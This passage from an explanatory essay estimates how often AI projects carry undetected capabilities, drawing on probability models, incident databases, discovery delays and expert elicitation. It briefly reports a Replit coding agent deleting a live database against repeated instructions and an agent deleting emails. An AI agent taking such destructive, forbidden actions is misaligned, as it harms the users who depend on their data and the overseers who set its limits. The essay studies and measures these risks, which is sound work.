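Suppose all 100,000 projects use one model, and there is a 5% chance that the model has the hidden ability. If it does, suppose one project in 5,000 brings the ability out without the developer noticing or being told. The average *p* is still 1 in 100,000, and the expected number of cases is still one. But there is now a 95% chance of no cases and a 5% chance of about 20, so the chance of at least one case has fallen from 63% to about 5%.

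Developers use more than one model. If ten models had 10,000 projects each, and each model had its own 5% chance of hiding the ability, the chance of at least one case would be about 36%. The models' chances are probably less independent than this assumes. *The ATOM Report* (2026) follows about 1,500 mainline open models, but people concentrate on a few of them. Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of downloads. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* also found that models derived from a common ancestor resemble each other significantly, so an ability that one Qwen derivative hides is likely to be present in many others.

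When many projects share a hidden ability, somebody is more likely to discover it. In the example with one model, 40 projects would elicit the ability, since *b* is 1 in 2,500. If each of their developers had only a 5% chance of noticing it and telling the public, the chance that at least one would is 87%.

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, complained that its private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes him blaming "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Some reports concerned flaws that developers had fixed weeks earlier. Under new rules, people should publicly report bugs they find with AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. The people sending these reports were looking for flaws in Linux, not for hidden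 abilities in their tools, but the duplicates show that a shared model can lead many strangers to the same discovery at about the same time.

The formula for independent projects suits companies that train models on their own private data better than it suits hobbyists who all use Claude or Qwen.

### What incident records leave out

Another approach is to count known cases instead of multiplying guesses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 publicly disclosed events that involved AI agents or similar systems, after merging 115 duplicates among 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source. In one event, from July 2025, a coding agent on the programming service Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. As with the OpenClaw agent that deleted emails, the agent's ability to do this should not have surprised anyone.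 The registry's labels cover how an event happened and what harm it caused, but not what the developer had believed beforehand, so they cannot be used to identify undetected capabilities.

The registry can't supply a failure rate either. In 336 records a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those, or 24%, involved real harm. But that percentage depends on who reported the cases. Across the whole registry, harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks and accidents, but in only 5 of the 285 from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the percentage would fall even if agents were no safer. Leaving out records from the ten websites that supplied the most raises the percentage from 24% to 40%.

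Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often it causes harm, and how often anyone reports the harm. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. One database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase must come from three entries that each summarized many cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company's decision to publish a figure can therefore multiply the estimate by thousands.

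Small developers are especially likely to be missing from incident databases. These databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that they overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, but journalists stop covering individual failures as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that underreporting is probably a much larger problem than overreporting.

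These biases affect the different senses of "more capable than realized" in opposite ways. Unforeseen behaviour looks more common than it is because people share surprising stories like the one about the voice message, while an agent that replied "I can't open this file" would not have made the news. Undetected capabilities look rarer than they are because a capability leaves no record until someone detects it.

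Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many events both lists missed. If two independent searches find 100 and 80 events, with 40 in common, the total is probably around 100 × 80/40, or 200. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their duplicates this way, because their sources overlap and are not random samples. Even a perfect sample of public reports would leave out events that nobody has noticed.

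Better data would have to come from inside projects. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with the organizations that run AI systems to get private audit data, including logs of near misses (failures that somebody caught before they took effect). Aviation already has a confidential system for such reports. Researchers could also test a random sample of projects, but to be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 100,000, they would have to test about 300,000 independent projects and find no cases. At $790 each, the combined median price of the seven HAL benchmarks, that would cost $237 million. Testing the most popular underlying models thoroughly would be far cheaper and would at least narrow down *a*.

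### How long abilities stay hidden

The number of undetected capabilities at any moment also depends on how long each one stays undetected. A few cases give some idea of the range.

| System | Ability | Time from release to discovery | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | writing web-page code from a description | about a month | an outsider's experiment |
| GPT-3 | solving problems better when it writes out the steps | one to two months | people playing a text game |
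| Claude Opus 4.6 | working out unfamiliar games, with a suitable scaffold | under two months | the launch of a benchmark |
| GPT-OSS-20b | spotting the FreeBSD flaw when shown the faulty function | about eight months | Anthropic's announcement of the flaw |
| Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' software | proposing toxic compounds | years | an invitation to a conference |

*GPT 3*, an online collection of experiments with GPT-3, describes the first case, in which Sharif Shameem got the model to write JSX, a language for building web pages. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict text in general, not to build websites.

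The second case shows how long a discovery can take to spread. In July 2020, anonymous users of the forum 4chan who were playing AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, noticed that characters did better at mathematics when they explained their steps, according to Virtual Uncle's *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google's Research Team Did*. Google researchers published their paper on the technique, chain-of-thought prompting, in January 2022. A developer who relied on research papers would have learned of it 18 months late. That delay may overstate how much developers were missing, because the technique helps strong models most and may have become popular only when models were good enough to benefit.

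In the last three cases, people discovered the capability only after somebody asked the right question. Opus 4.6 could presumably have played such games on the day of its release, but ARC-AGI-3 did not exist yet, and until it did, effort alone would not have helped much in finding this ability.

An average of these delays would be too short, because the list can include only abilities that somebody has already found. Suppose people discover half of all hidden abilities one month after release and the other half after five years. A researcher who looked at two years would find only the first half, and would conclude that discovery takes a month.

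The difference greatly affects how many such systems are in use now. If new cases arise at a steady rate, the average number hidden at any time is that rate multiplied by how long each stays hidden. At 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, developers add 73,000 a year. If one in 100,000 starts out with an undetected capability, 0.73 new cases arise each year. If each stays hidden for six weeks, the average number hidden is 0.08, and if each stays hidden for five years, the average eventually reaches 3.7. A case also ends when the developer stops using the system, even if nobody ever discovers the capability.

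### Asking experts

Forecasters and specialists could estimate the factors that nobody can measure. If they disagree about *p*, averaging their estimates before applying the formula overstates the chance of at least one case. For example, if *p* is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million, the chance of at least one case among 100,000 projects is 63% with the first value and 1% with the second, which average to 32%. Averaging the two values of *p* first gives 40%. That is too high because the uncertainty affects every project at once, which is also why the formula fails when projects share a model.

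Mengesha and colleagues would ask experts for a plausible range only when public data cannot support even a rough estimate. They recommend giving no estimate if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. By that standard, no single figure can be given for all small developers, because the project counts alone differ by a factor of more than 3,000, even before *a* and *b* are estimated.

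A narrower question would be easier to answer. Mengesha and colleagues suggest specifying a group, what exposes it to the risk, a countable event, and a period. For example, a researcher might take the open models that developers retrained on code this year and ask how many now beat their original model's published score on a fixed hacking test without their developers having checked. Testing a random sample of 300 and asking each developer whether they had checked would be affordable. If the researcher found no cases, the true share would probably be below 1%. That result would replace one of the guesses with a measurement, though it would still allow hundreds of cases among 73,000 new derivatives.
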